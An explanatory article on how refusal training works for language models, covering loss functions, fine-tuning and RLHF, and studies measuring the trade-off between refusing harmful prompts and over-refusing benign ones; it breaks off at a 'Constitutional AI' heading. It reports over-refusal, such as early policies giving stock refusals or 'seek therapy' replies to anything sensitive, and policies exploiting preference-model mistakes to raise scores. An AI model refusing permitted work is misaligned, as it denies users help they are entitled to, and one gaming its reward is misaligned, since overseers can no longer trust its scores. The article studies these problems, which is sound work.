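# The training objective that makes language models refuse harmful requests

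## What refusal training is and where it fits in building a model

Refusal training is the part of a language model's development that teaches it to decline some requests while still answering the rest. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that write text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. A model asked for help breaking into a house will often give instructions before refusal training, but afterward it will typically reply with some version of "I cannot help with that".

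A harmful prompt is a request that the model should not fulfil, according to the developer's policy or the people who label the training data. A benign prompt is one that the model should answer in full. Dual-use prompts fall between the two because their intent is unclear and an answer could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, give "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example of a request whose intent is a matter of judgement, since security professionals and criminals both have reason to ask. A refusal is any response that declines the request, with or without an explanation or an alternative. Refusing a benign prompt is over-refusal. A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer but would be useless, so Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned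 Your Model*, report both the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer and the share of benign prompts that the model refuses.

Much of this work goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant should make a clear attempt at the task, so long as the task does no harm. An honest one should give accurate information and admit uncertainty. A harmless one should politely refuse to aid in a dangerous act, such as building a bomb, and ideally should recognise the same request in disguise. Askell, Bai and colleagues expected helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict, and refusal training is largely an attempt to resolve that conflict.

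### Tokens, responses and log-likelihood

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt x and the text generated so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal in one run and compliance in another, and training changes how likely each is.

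The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a response opens with "I" with probability 0.4, "cannot" follows with probability 0.5, and "help" follows that with probability 0.9. Multiplying these gives the opening "I cannot help" a probability of 0.18. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to write the probability of a response as the probability of its opening times the probability of the continuation given that opening. A model can be unlikely to write "I cannot" but very likely to refuse once it has.

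The product of a response's token probabilities shrinks fast as the response gets longer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, print the start of a 325-token refusal from one of Meta's Llama chat models. If each token had a probability of 0.9, the whole response would have a probability of roughly one in 700 trillion. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, about −34 in this case. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the likelier the response. The probability of one particular refusal differs from the probability of refusing, which is the total over all the ways the model could word a refusal.

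The probabilities come from the text on which developers train the model. Wang and colleagues showed how direct this link is in an experiment on Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a late portion of the training data, then forced the model to begin its answers to maths problems with "Chicken". When trained on the original data, the model favoured continuations such as "Little", but when trained on the edited data, it continued with a comma and "Let" or "so", as it would after "Okay". Accuracy on the problems rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

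### Why a model complies without refusal training

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, raises the log-likelihood the model assigns to an enormous body of text. The objective is the same whether the text is a tiramisu recipe or instructions for making a bomb. If questions in the text are usually followed by answers, the model learns to answer questions. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two pretrained models and had GPT-4 judge the results. Llama-2-7B gave harmful output on 68.6% of them and Google's Gemma-7B on 85.4%. The versions that had been through their makers' safety training did so on 0% and 2.1%, respectively.

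Other tests of pretrained models give much lower numbers. Neuwinger and colleagues got unsafe answers to only 14.2% of multilingual harmful prompts from the pretrained Apertus-8B, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports 9.89% for an ordinary pretrained model on a different test. The tests differ in their models, prompts and judges. A pretrained model may also produce off-topic text instead of an answer, which a judge that counts only unsafe compliance will score as safe. The high figures therefore show that some pretrained models comply readily, but they don't establish a general rate.

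Training a model to be helpful can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests, because it learns to follow instructions reliably, including harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an instruction-tuned model, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful prompts, but its maker has not disclosed how it was trained, so the cause is uncertain. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides clearer evidence by comparing models trained on judgements of helpfulness alone with models trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harm. The helpful-only models were "far easier to red-team", meaning that people could provoke harmful responses from them much more easily.

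Askell and colleagues gave their models a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations showing how a good assistant talks. None of the conversations contained a refusal of a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The character of a decent assistant, which models pick up from their training text, seems to include some caution that refusal training can build on.

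Researchers sometimes want a model without refusals, called a helpful-only model. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* lists sensitive research on training other models as one use for such a model. The paper also raises the concern that training a model to answer harmful prompts could make it respond harmfully to benign ones.

### The order of training

Few developers publish their full training recipe, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does, and its account of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model shows how small a part refusals play in training. The model was first pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. It then went through a shorter "midtraining" stage, with more mathematics, code and question-answering, and a stage that taught it to handle long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the project's 56 days, and all the training that turns a text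 predictor into an assistant fit into the other nine.

The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers assemble prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-likelihood of those responses. Refusals usually enter training at this stage, as the good responses to harmful prompts. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) describes a small dataset of this kind, with 1,800 ordinary instructions, such as asking for the steps to make a tiramisu, and 200 harmful ones, such as asking for the steps to make a bomb. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, 86,224 of the 2,253,916 SFT prompts, a little under 4%, came from safety collections.

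Including refusals in the training data does not guarantee that the model learns them. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil-language model, describes a user who asked how to disable security logging on a work laptop before copying files from it. One training checkpoint answered the question despite 47 refusal examples written for that scenario. The released model also answered, opening with "sure, here are the steps" and listing Windows menus that do not exist.

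After SFT, developers train the model on comparisons and scores instead of examples. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they use pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When the scores come from a preference model, a second model trained to predict which response people would prefer, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses rather than a company's content rules.

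The Olmo team used DPO and then RL. Of the 200,000 DPO prompts, 11,881 (about 6%) came from safety collections. The roughly 105,000 RL prompts covered mathematics, coding, precise instruction-following and general chat, with no safety category. The model's safety score still rose from 65.3 after DPO to 68.8 after RL, and to 83.6 when the team ran RL about three times as long. The gain is hard to attribute because some of the general-chat prompts came from an older collection that may itself contain safety prompts. Even so, refusal behaviour can change a lot during a stage that wasn't designed to change it.

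Other developers arrange the stages differently. Bai and colleagues skipped a separate SFT stage and relied on RL. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes SFT on responses that reason about a refusal policy, followed by RL on both benign and harmful queries. *Beyond Safe Data* moves part of this training into pretraining, and its best variant cut the rate of successful attacks from 9.89% to 1.01% before any fine-tuning.

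### Who decides what is harmful

Before any of these stages can begin, someone has to label prompts or responses as harmful, and developers have used very different sources for those labels. Bai and colleagues mostly relied on the intuition of crowdworkers, who tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two responses. The researchers hoped that a variety of views would make up for the lack of a fixed standard. When Anthropic researchers labelled about 320 comparisons from the project's data, which covered helpfulness as well as harm, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

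A list of harm categories is firmer, such as the 11 harmful uses covered by the test set that Qi and colleagues used. But a category only identifies a subject and doesn't settle which borderline requests are harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with innocent ones and asked safety experts to check the results. The experts agreed with 91% of the labels on harmful prompts but only 65% of those on benign ones. When they rejected a benign label, it was often because they thought a softened or fictional version was still harmful. Some refusals counted as over-refusal may therefore be ones that an expert would defend.

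Large developers now tend to write the rules down. At OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues assign each safety-related prompt to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of which outputs are safe. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly states how the company wants its models to behave overall, and acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully match it. xAI says it aims to refuse requests that show "a clear intent to violate the law". This is narrower than the 2021 definition of harmlessness, under which an assistant should also avoid being offensive or discriminatory. Askell and colleagues anticipated such differences, noting that judgements of harm vary between people, cultures and contexts. They held that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for the definition it uses.

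### Refusals inside the model and filters around it

A developer can also block harmful requests with a filter, a separate program that checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, or the response before it reaches the user, and stops anything it classifies as harmful. To the user, the result may look the same as a refusal. Unlike refusal training, though, a filter does not change the model's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities of its outputs.

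The same components can be used for training or filtering. Askell and colleagues point out that a preference model can act as a filter as well as provide scores for RL. Bai and colleagues tried a method that flags requests unlike those a model normally receives, and found that it could reject most strange and harmful requests after seeing few harmful examples or none. A filter is easier to update than trained refusals because the main model doesn't have to be retrained. But it protects only the service that runs it, because anyone who downloads an open model gets the trained refusals and can leave out the filter. Applications shouldn't rely on training alone either. *Agaram 2.5B* advises people building on the model to display crisis helplines themselves, even though the model's training included pointing users to them.

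### Measuring change and scoring preferences

Two more pieces of mathematics recur in the methods for training refusals. The first, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes i, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × log( P(i) / Q(i) )

Suppose a pretrained model opens its response to a harmful prompt with a refusing word 10% of the time, and after training it does so 99% of the time. If we treat the opening as a choice between refusing and not refusing, the KL divergence of the trained model from the original is about 2.2, using natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. The order matters, and the divergence of the original from the trained model is about 3.8. Bai and colleagues subtract a small multiple of the divergence from the score during RL to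 discourage the policy from straying far from its starting point. Qi and colleagues compute it token by token to find where in a response safety training has changed the model.

The second is the Bradley–Terry formula, which connects scores to choices. A preference model gives each response a single number, and the formula converts the gap between two numbers into the probability that a person would prefer response A to response B:

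P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 88%. Developers fit the preference model by adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them, and the formula alone doesn't set a score below which a response is unsafe. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper, adds such a threshold with a separate model of harm.

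## The refusal objective as a formula and as supervised fine-tuning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, a paper on training models to reason before they refuse, write the goal of refusal training as a mapping from prompts to responses. Let X_h be the set of harmful prompts and X_b the set of benign ones, and let Y_r be the set of refusals and Y_c the set of compliant answers. The model's response y to a prompt x should then satisfy

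y ∈ Y_r if x ∈ X_h

y ∈ Y_c if x ∈ X_b

where ∈ means "belongs to".

The mapping assumes that someone has already sorted the prompts, so a dual-use prompt has to go into one set or the other. It also assumes that every response is either a refusal or an answer, but some responses don't fit neatly into either category. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, had annotators read 300 responses from models that can write Arabic. Among the responses to harmful prompts, 44 were not effective refusals. Of those, only 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some help, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user toward something safe.

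### A loss with two terms

To train a model toward this goal, developers need a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour improves. The basic loss for refusal training has one term for each set of prompts:

L(θ) = E[ −log π_θ(r | x) ] + λ × E[ −log π_θ(y | x′) ]

θ stands for the model's weights and π_θ for the policy. In the first term, x is a harmful prompt and r is a refusal of it. In the second, x′ is a benign prompt and y is a good answer. E denotes the average over the training examples, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. The negative logarithm penalizes unlikely responses much more than likely ones. A response with a probability of 95% adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one with a probability of 5% adds about 3.

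Researchers write the weight in different ways. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the refusal term by α and the benign term by 1 − α, so a larger α puts more weight on refusal. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 when they fine-tuned a Llama chat model on 256 safety examples, which gave the benign term four times the weight of the refusal term (λ = 4 in the formula above).

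The benign term can also take another form. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, use a KL divergence. They take the original model's answer to a benign prompt and, at each token, penalise the new model for moving its next-token probabilities away from the original's. This is closer to the likelihood version than it looks. If the benign answers are random samples from the original model π₀, then on average

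E[ −log π_θ(y | x′) ] = D(π₀ ‖ π_θ) + H(π₀)

where H(π₀), the entropy of the original model, measures how varied its answers are and stays fixed during training. Lowering the left-hand side therefore lowers the divergence. Qi and colleagues used benign answers of this kind, written by the model they were about to train, and called the dataset a "utility anchor".

A KL term that keeps the model close to the original tends to preserve the original's faults as well as its strengths. If the original model refuses some benign prompts, the new model will tend to refuse them too, whereas training on good answers from another source would help to remove those refusals.

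### Four different objectives

Minimising the loss above raises the likelihood of one reference refusal, in the exact wording of the training data. Researchers often describe refusal training more broadly, as maximising the probability of a refusal, which fits some methods better than others. Suppose a model declines a harmful prompt with "I cannot help with that" 30% of the time and with "I'm sorry, but no" 60% of the time, and complies in the remaining 10%. Training on the "I cannot" wording might raise it to 85% and cut the "I'm sorry" wording to 5%. The loss would fall from 1.20 to 0.16, but the model would still comply 10% of the time.

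Developers care more about the total probability of all refusals than the probability of any single one. No one can list every possible refusal, but in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) approximate the total by adding up the probabilities of a fixed set of openings, including "I cannot" and "I apologize". They use the sum to monitor training, not as a loss. The measure is rough because the set leaves out some refusal openings and includes "No,", which can also begin a good answer. The true total is always at least as large as the probability of any single refusal, so pushing one reference refusal close to 100% guarantees that the model will almost always refuse.

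Reinforcement learning optimises an expected score:

J(θ) = E[ s(x, y) ]

where the policy itself writes the response y, and s is the score that the response earns. If s is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, then J on harmful prompts equals the total probability of refusing. Zhang and colleagues use something close to this, with a check for refusal phrases that adds to the score on harmful prompts and subtracts from it on benign ones.

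But a score can measure anything. Bai and colleagues used

s = preference score − 0.001 × D(policy ‖ original policy)

and nothing in this expression refers to refusals. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was worth less than 0.1 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 moves a predicted preference only from 50% to about 52.5%. The preference model therefore determined nearly all of the score, and the policy learned to refuse because refusals scored well. Bai and colleagues suspected that a reply like "I can't answer that" was enough for a very good score on harmful prompts.

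A developer can also maximise a helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score of the model's responses below a limit, as in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). A refusal stays within the limit, but so does any harmless answer, and Dai and colleagues point out that a safe refusal can still be unhelpful.

Neither Bai and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues directly maximise the likelihood of a refusal. Their policies refuse only to the extent that refusing earns a good score or keeps harm within the limit. If a response that explains the danger or offers a safe alternative scores better, training will favour that response, even if nobody wrote it as an example.

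### Why the loss needs a benign term

If the aim is to make a model refuse harmful prompts, training on harmful prompts alone might seem sufficient. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a model's decision to refuse depends on a single number, the refusal logit:

refusal logit = a + b × z

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit))

Here z is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The number a measures the model's general tendency to refuse, and b measures the extra tendency when the prompt is harmful. If a starts at −3 and b at 0, the model initially refuses about 5% of prompts of either kind.

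Training on harmful prompts alone now lowers −log P(refusal) in small steps. The slope of the loss is −(1 − P) with respect to a and −(1 − P) × z with respect to b. Since z is always 1 for these prompts, the slopes are equal and every step raises a and b by the same amount. By the time the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, which takes a logit of 3, a has risen to 0 and b to 3. The logit for a benign prompt is a alone, so the model now refuses 50% of benign prompts. With no benign prompts in the training data, refusing every prompt fits the data as well as refusing only harmful ones.

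The benign term supplies that contrast. The loss on a benign prompt is −log(1 − P). Its slope is P with respect to a and zero with respect to b, so training on it lowers a and doesn't change b. If the two terms have equal weight, refusal of benign prompts rises to about 22%, then falls to about 7% by the time refusal of harmful prompts reaches 95%. It rises at first because the model starts out complying with almost every prompt, so the gradient is large on harmful prompts and small on benign ones.

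Lu and colleagues saw a similar drift in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, while training it on a mixture of ordinary answers and refusals. In the early and middle phases of training, the refusal probability reached about 10% on ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe what happens when a hurricane forms.

Zbib and colleagues ran the harmful-only version of the experiment on five open chat models. Llama-3-8B refused 10.4% of benign prompts at the start, 26.5% after five training steps and 100% after ten. Each step used 32 examples, so ten steps took about 320 refusals. Qwen2.5-3B changed more slowly. After 20 steps it refused 95.7% of harmful prompts and 37.8% of benign ones, close to the invented example, and after 100 steps it refused 93.7% of benign prompts. All five models already refused most harmful prompts before the experiment, so unlike the invented model, they began with some ability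 to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, but they lost nearly all of it during training.

Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, so an increase in refusals of benign prompts might not come from the harmful data. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this with a control and found that training only on harmful prompts caused most of the increase. They trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful prompts with safe responses, and another copy on the same number of ordinary benign prompts. Refusal of plain benign prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36% in the copies trained on harmful prompts, and to 4.7% in the control. On benign prompts that resemble attacks, such as elaborate role-play set-ups with an innocent request inside, refusal rose from 20–22% to 74–84% in the copies trained on harmful prompts, and to 28–32% in the control.

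### Supervised fine-tuning on refusals

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the two-term loss directly when the training data mix refusals of harmful prompts with answers to benign ones. Developers don't need to set λ, because the share of refusals in the mixture determines the weight on refusing. With 1,000 refusals added to 20,000 ordinary examples, that weight is a little under 5% if every example counts equally.

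The harmful prompts often come from records of people trying to provoke bad behaviour. Good refusals are harder to find. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from one such dataset, released by Anthropic. The recorded replies often contained no refusal, so they had GPT-3.5-turbo write new responses, most of which were refusals, and reviewed them by hand. When the prompt asked for a guide to breaking into a house, for instance, the new response declined on legal grounds and offered help with something lawful.

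Refusals taken from another model have that model's tone and structure, which may not match those of the model being trained. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch "response drift" and avoids it by using the model's own refusals and benign answers as training targets. Gupta and colleagues also took their targets from the model itself. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 adversarial prompts and used a vote of three classifiers to decide whether each response was harmful. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they kept the 2,388 prompts that had produced both harmful and safe responses, and used one of the safe responses to each prompt as the target. This method only works for prompts that the model already answers safely some of the time, but all except five of the 5,000 met that condition.

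Training then goes through the reference refusal token by token. At each position, the gradient, which gives the direction of the adjustment, pushes the correct token's logit up by 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability, and pushes every other token's logit down by that token's own probability. Suppose the reference refusal begins with "I", and the model gives "I" a 5% chance of opening the response and "Sure" an 80% chance. The gradient pushes the logit of "I" up by 0.95 and the logit of "Sure" down by 0.80. Once "I" reaches 95%, the upward push is only 0.05, so further training barely raises its probability.

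The harmful answer does not appear in this loss, so it becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 100%. One purpose of training on pairs of good and bad responses is to lower the probability of the bad one directly.

Every prompt runs through the same weights, so each update also changes how the model responds to prompts outside the training data. According to Lu and colleagues' analysis, a refusal learned on one prompt spreads to another roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts act on the model's weights. This spread is why a few hundred refusals can cover harmful requests that no one thought to include, and also why the model refuses some benign prompts.

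### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned open models on general instructions without deliberately including any safety data. Bianchi and colleagues tested how little safety data would fix this. They started with 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 harmful instructions with safe responses. They trained LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B on these mixtures and found similar patterns in all three.

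Without the added data, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harm scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. The model didn't become less capable. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

Training on 2,000 safety examples also made the model over-cautious on more than half of the 50 prompts from XSTest, which are safe but superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds in a garden. Bianchi and colleagues speculated that the training data contained too few safe prompts of this kind. That fits the logic of the benign term, since Alpaca's everyday instructions could teach the model to answer everyday requests but offered little evidence that a request containing the word "kill"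 might be safe.

The form of the training prompts also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues had rewritten their questions as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten ones.

The study tested only direct requests, not deliberate attacks, and used at most 2,000 safety examples. The model that scored harm was trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke harm, and it wrongly rated answers to ordinary instructions as harmful. The main pattern held when the researchers retrained the scorer on data that included helpful conversations.

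### What later work changed

The basic recipe still works on newer models, but it also still makes them refuse many benign prompts. Lu and colleagues repeated it with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals written by GPT-4o. Llama-3-8B then responded safely to 93% of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B to 95% and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to 72%. But on OR-Bench, a collection of benign prompts that look harmful, the three models refused 41%, 66% and 28%, respectively.

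One response is to adjust the proportion of refusals. Zbib and colleagues varied it across their five models and measured refusal on about 10,800 benign and 1,250 harmful Arabic prompts. Each cell below gives the percentage of prompts refused, first for benign prompts and then for harmful ones.

| Model | Before training | Refusals only, 100 steps | 30% refusals | 5% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
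| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 28.1 / 94.7 | 17.7 / 92.4 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 97.1 / 100.0 | 14.9 / 88.2 (25% refusals) | 8.6 / 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 35.9 / 95.5 | 26.1 / 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 93.7 / 100.0 | 35.3 / 96.3 | 22.6 / 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 94.9 / 100.0 | 30.6 / 96.0 | 18.8 / 92.0 |

For every model except Fanar, cutting refusals from 30% of the data to 5% lowered benign refusal by 10 to 13 points and harmful refusal by only 2 to 4. Fanar's harmful refusal fell more and its benign refusal fell less, although it still ended with far less over-refusal than it had at the start. The runs also differed in the amount of training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the proportion, and Zbib and colleagues warn against applying one model's best ratio to another. Still, a small share of refusals can have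 a large effect. The safety share in the Olmo 3 training data, just under 4%, falls within the range that Bianchi and colleagues tried.

Adding more refusals can even backfire. *DataRx* (2026) studies what happens when developers fine-tune a chat model on maths problems and mix in safety examples to keep it safe. Safer models generally also refused more harmless requests. With one safety dataset, a small number of examples sharply reduced successful attacks, but adding more sometimes made attacks succeed more often. The paper suggests this happened because the examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to them.

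The larger change since 2023 has been in the choice of benign data. Xue and colleagues took harmful training prompts and removed only the harmful part, so that a request for help stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became a request for help retrieving them legally. They fine-tuned a version of Llama-3 that had no safety training, using either 248 benign examples made this way or about 22,000 from Alpaca. The model trained with Alpaca refused 95.8% of the primary-school maths problems in a standard test, compared with 1% for the model trained with the 248 matched examples. Refusal on OR-Bench fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, which is still very high. Safety worsened slightly, with the share of harmful prompts that got past the model rising from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8%, depending on the test. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the figures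 are approximate, but that can't explain a 95-point gap on the maths problems.

Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off on a smaller scale. When they alternated harmful prompts with benign ones that resemble attacks, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on plain benign prompts fell from 32–36% to 14–17%. The attack success rate on their main test rose from 2–3% to 5–8%, still below the original model's 11.5%.

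Borderline benign data doesn't always help. When Lu and colleagues added the benign half of XSTest to their mixture, refusal on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B, did not change for Llama-3-8B and rose slightly for Qwen2.5-1.5B. One possible reason is that such data mostly reduces refusals of prompts similar to it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a generator that turns each harmful training prompt into two new prompts on the same topic, a harmful paraphrase for the model to refuse and a benign counterpart for it to answer. Training on the benign counterparts mainly reduced refusals of similar held-out counterparts. To reduce refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the researchers needed a separate set of dangerous-sounding prompts.

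## Reinforcement learning from human and AI judgements of harm

Supervised fine-tuning needs a person or another model to write a good response to every prompt in the training data. Judging responses is easier than writing them. Someone who would struggle to draft the ideal reply to a request for a bank-robbery plan can still tell which of two replies is worse. Bai and colleagues trained their models on judgements like these, and the models learned to refuse even though nobody had written refusals for them to imitate.

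### Collecting the judgements

Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to get the model to assist with a harmful goal or use toxic language, and picked the *more harmful* response. Each conversation continued from the response they picked, so conversations in the harmlessness task tended to become more harmful. The researchers chose this design because they also wanted to study how far people could push a model into bad behaviour. They later concluded that the design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

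The first round of data contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, with around four comparisons per conversation. Later rounds used better models and concentrated on helpfulness. One added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the last added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness data. Almost all the harmlessness data therefore came from the project's first model.

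The researchers did only light quality checks, assessing how well the crowdworkers wrote but not whether their choices were right. At one stage, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. The researchers left out comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

### From comparisons to a policy

The preference model starts out as an ordinary language model. Bai and colleagues first trained it on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on the crowdworkers' choices. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to those choices means minimising

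L = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(s(worse) − s(better))) )

where s is the score that the preference model gives a response. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the better response leads by 2 points. In the harmlessness data, the response that the worker picked is the worse one, so training lowers its score relative to the other.

The policy then writes one response, of at most 128 tokens, to each prompt. About 137,000 of the prompts came from the crowdworkers' conversations, and a language model wrote another 369,000. Each response earns the reward given earlier, the preference score minus λ × D(policy ‖ original policy), with λ = 0.001. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes a response's tokens more likely if the response earned more than expected and less likely if it earned less. PPO also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than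 a set fraction of its previous value in one update, in this case about 20%, so that a single batch of scores can't change the model drastically.

The KL penalty has a simple effect in theory. For any prompt, the policy that maximises the reward is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( s(x, y) / λ )

where π₀ is the original policy and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the original policy refuses a prompt 5% of the time and complies otherwise, and a refusal scores 1 point higher than compliance. With λ = 1, the best policy refuses only 12.5% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it refuses 99.9% of the time. With λ = 0.001, a lead of just 0.01 points would be enough to reach 99.9%.

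Training stopped long before the policy reached that extreme, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary". PPO's small steps and the short training probably did more than the penalty did to keep the policy near its starting point. For much of the training, the gain in preference score was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

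A policy can earn a high score without giving a better response by exploiting mistakes in the preference model. To test for this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They trained a policy against one of the models and used the other to check its progress. The two models' scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model that supplied the reward scored the policy higher than the other did. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

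### Why the early models were too cautious

Preference models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which response people had judged less harmful, and models trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness. A model that had learned nothing about harm would be right about half the time, so a score far below that means the model has learned to prefer the more harmful response. When someone asks how to rob a bank, for example, the response with the better plan is both more helpful and more harmful, so a model that rewards helpfulness will reliably pick the more harmful one.

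Training on a mixture of the two datasets largely solved this problem for the preference model. Bai and colleagues suggested that such a model may first identify the type of prompt, then score the response accordingly. Larger models handled the mixture better. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter preference model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

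The policies were harder to fix. Early in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling a user who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help. Bai and colleagues compared one policy's scores during training with those of the responses in the human comparisons. On prompts meant to provoke harm, the policy's average score lay in the upper tail of the human data, where there were few examples to check whether the preference model was still accurate. On ordinary requests for help, its score was well within the range of the data and could still rise. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, which would make a model very difficult to provoke but not very useful.

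One explanation is that a policy can easily learn to give a stock reply such as "I can't answer that" whenever a prompt looks harmful, whereas being helpful requires a different answer to every question. If a flat refusal is the least harmful response available, further training can't find a better one.

A better response could explain why a request is harmful, and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues called a model that does this a "hostage negotiator". But their data rarely contained such responses, so after the first turn of a conversation it showed models what to avoid but very little about what to do instead. For example, if a worker has already drawn the model into planning a robbery, they may have to choose between a detailed plan and a vague one. Picking the detailed plan as more harmful teaches the preference model that the vague plan is better, but gives it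 no information about how a thoughtful reply would compare with either.

The immediate remedy, which Bai and colleagues described as a partial solution, was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Their final model did not get better during training at assigning a higher probability to the less harmful response in a pair, and they suspected the many helpfulness prompts were the reason. For the longer term, they planned to have workers choose the best response to a harmful prompt. An early attempt had run into trouble because some workers were confused by having to provoke harm and then reward the model for avoiding it.

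Bai and colleagues did not run a controlled test of the two ways of collecting data, so their diagnosis of what went wrong is plausible but unconfirmed. The diagnosis also leaves open whether workers would have preferred a thoughtful explanation to a flat refusal if they had seen both. Dai and colleagues later handled the conflict differently, by training separate models of helpfulness and harm.

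### Constitutional AI

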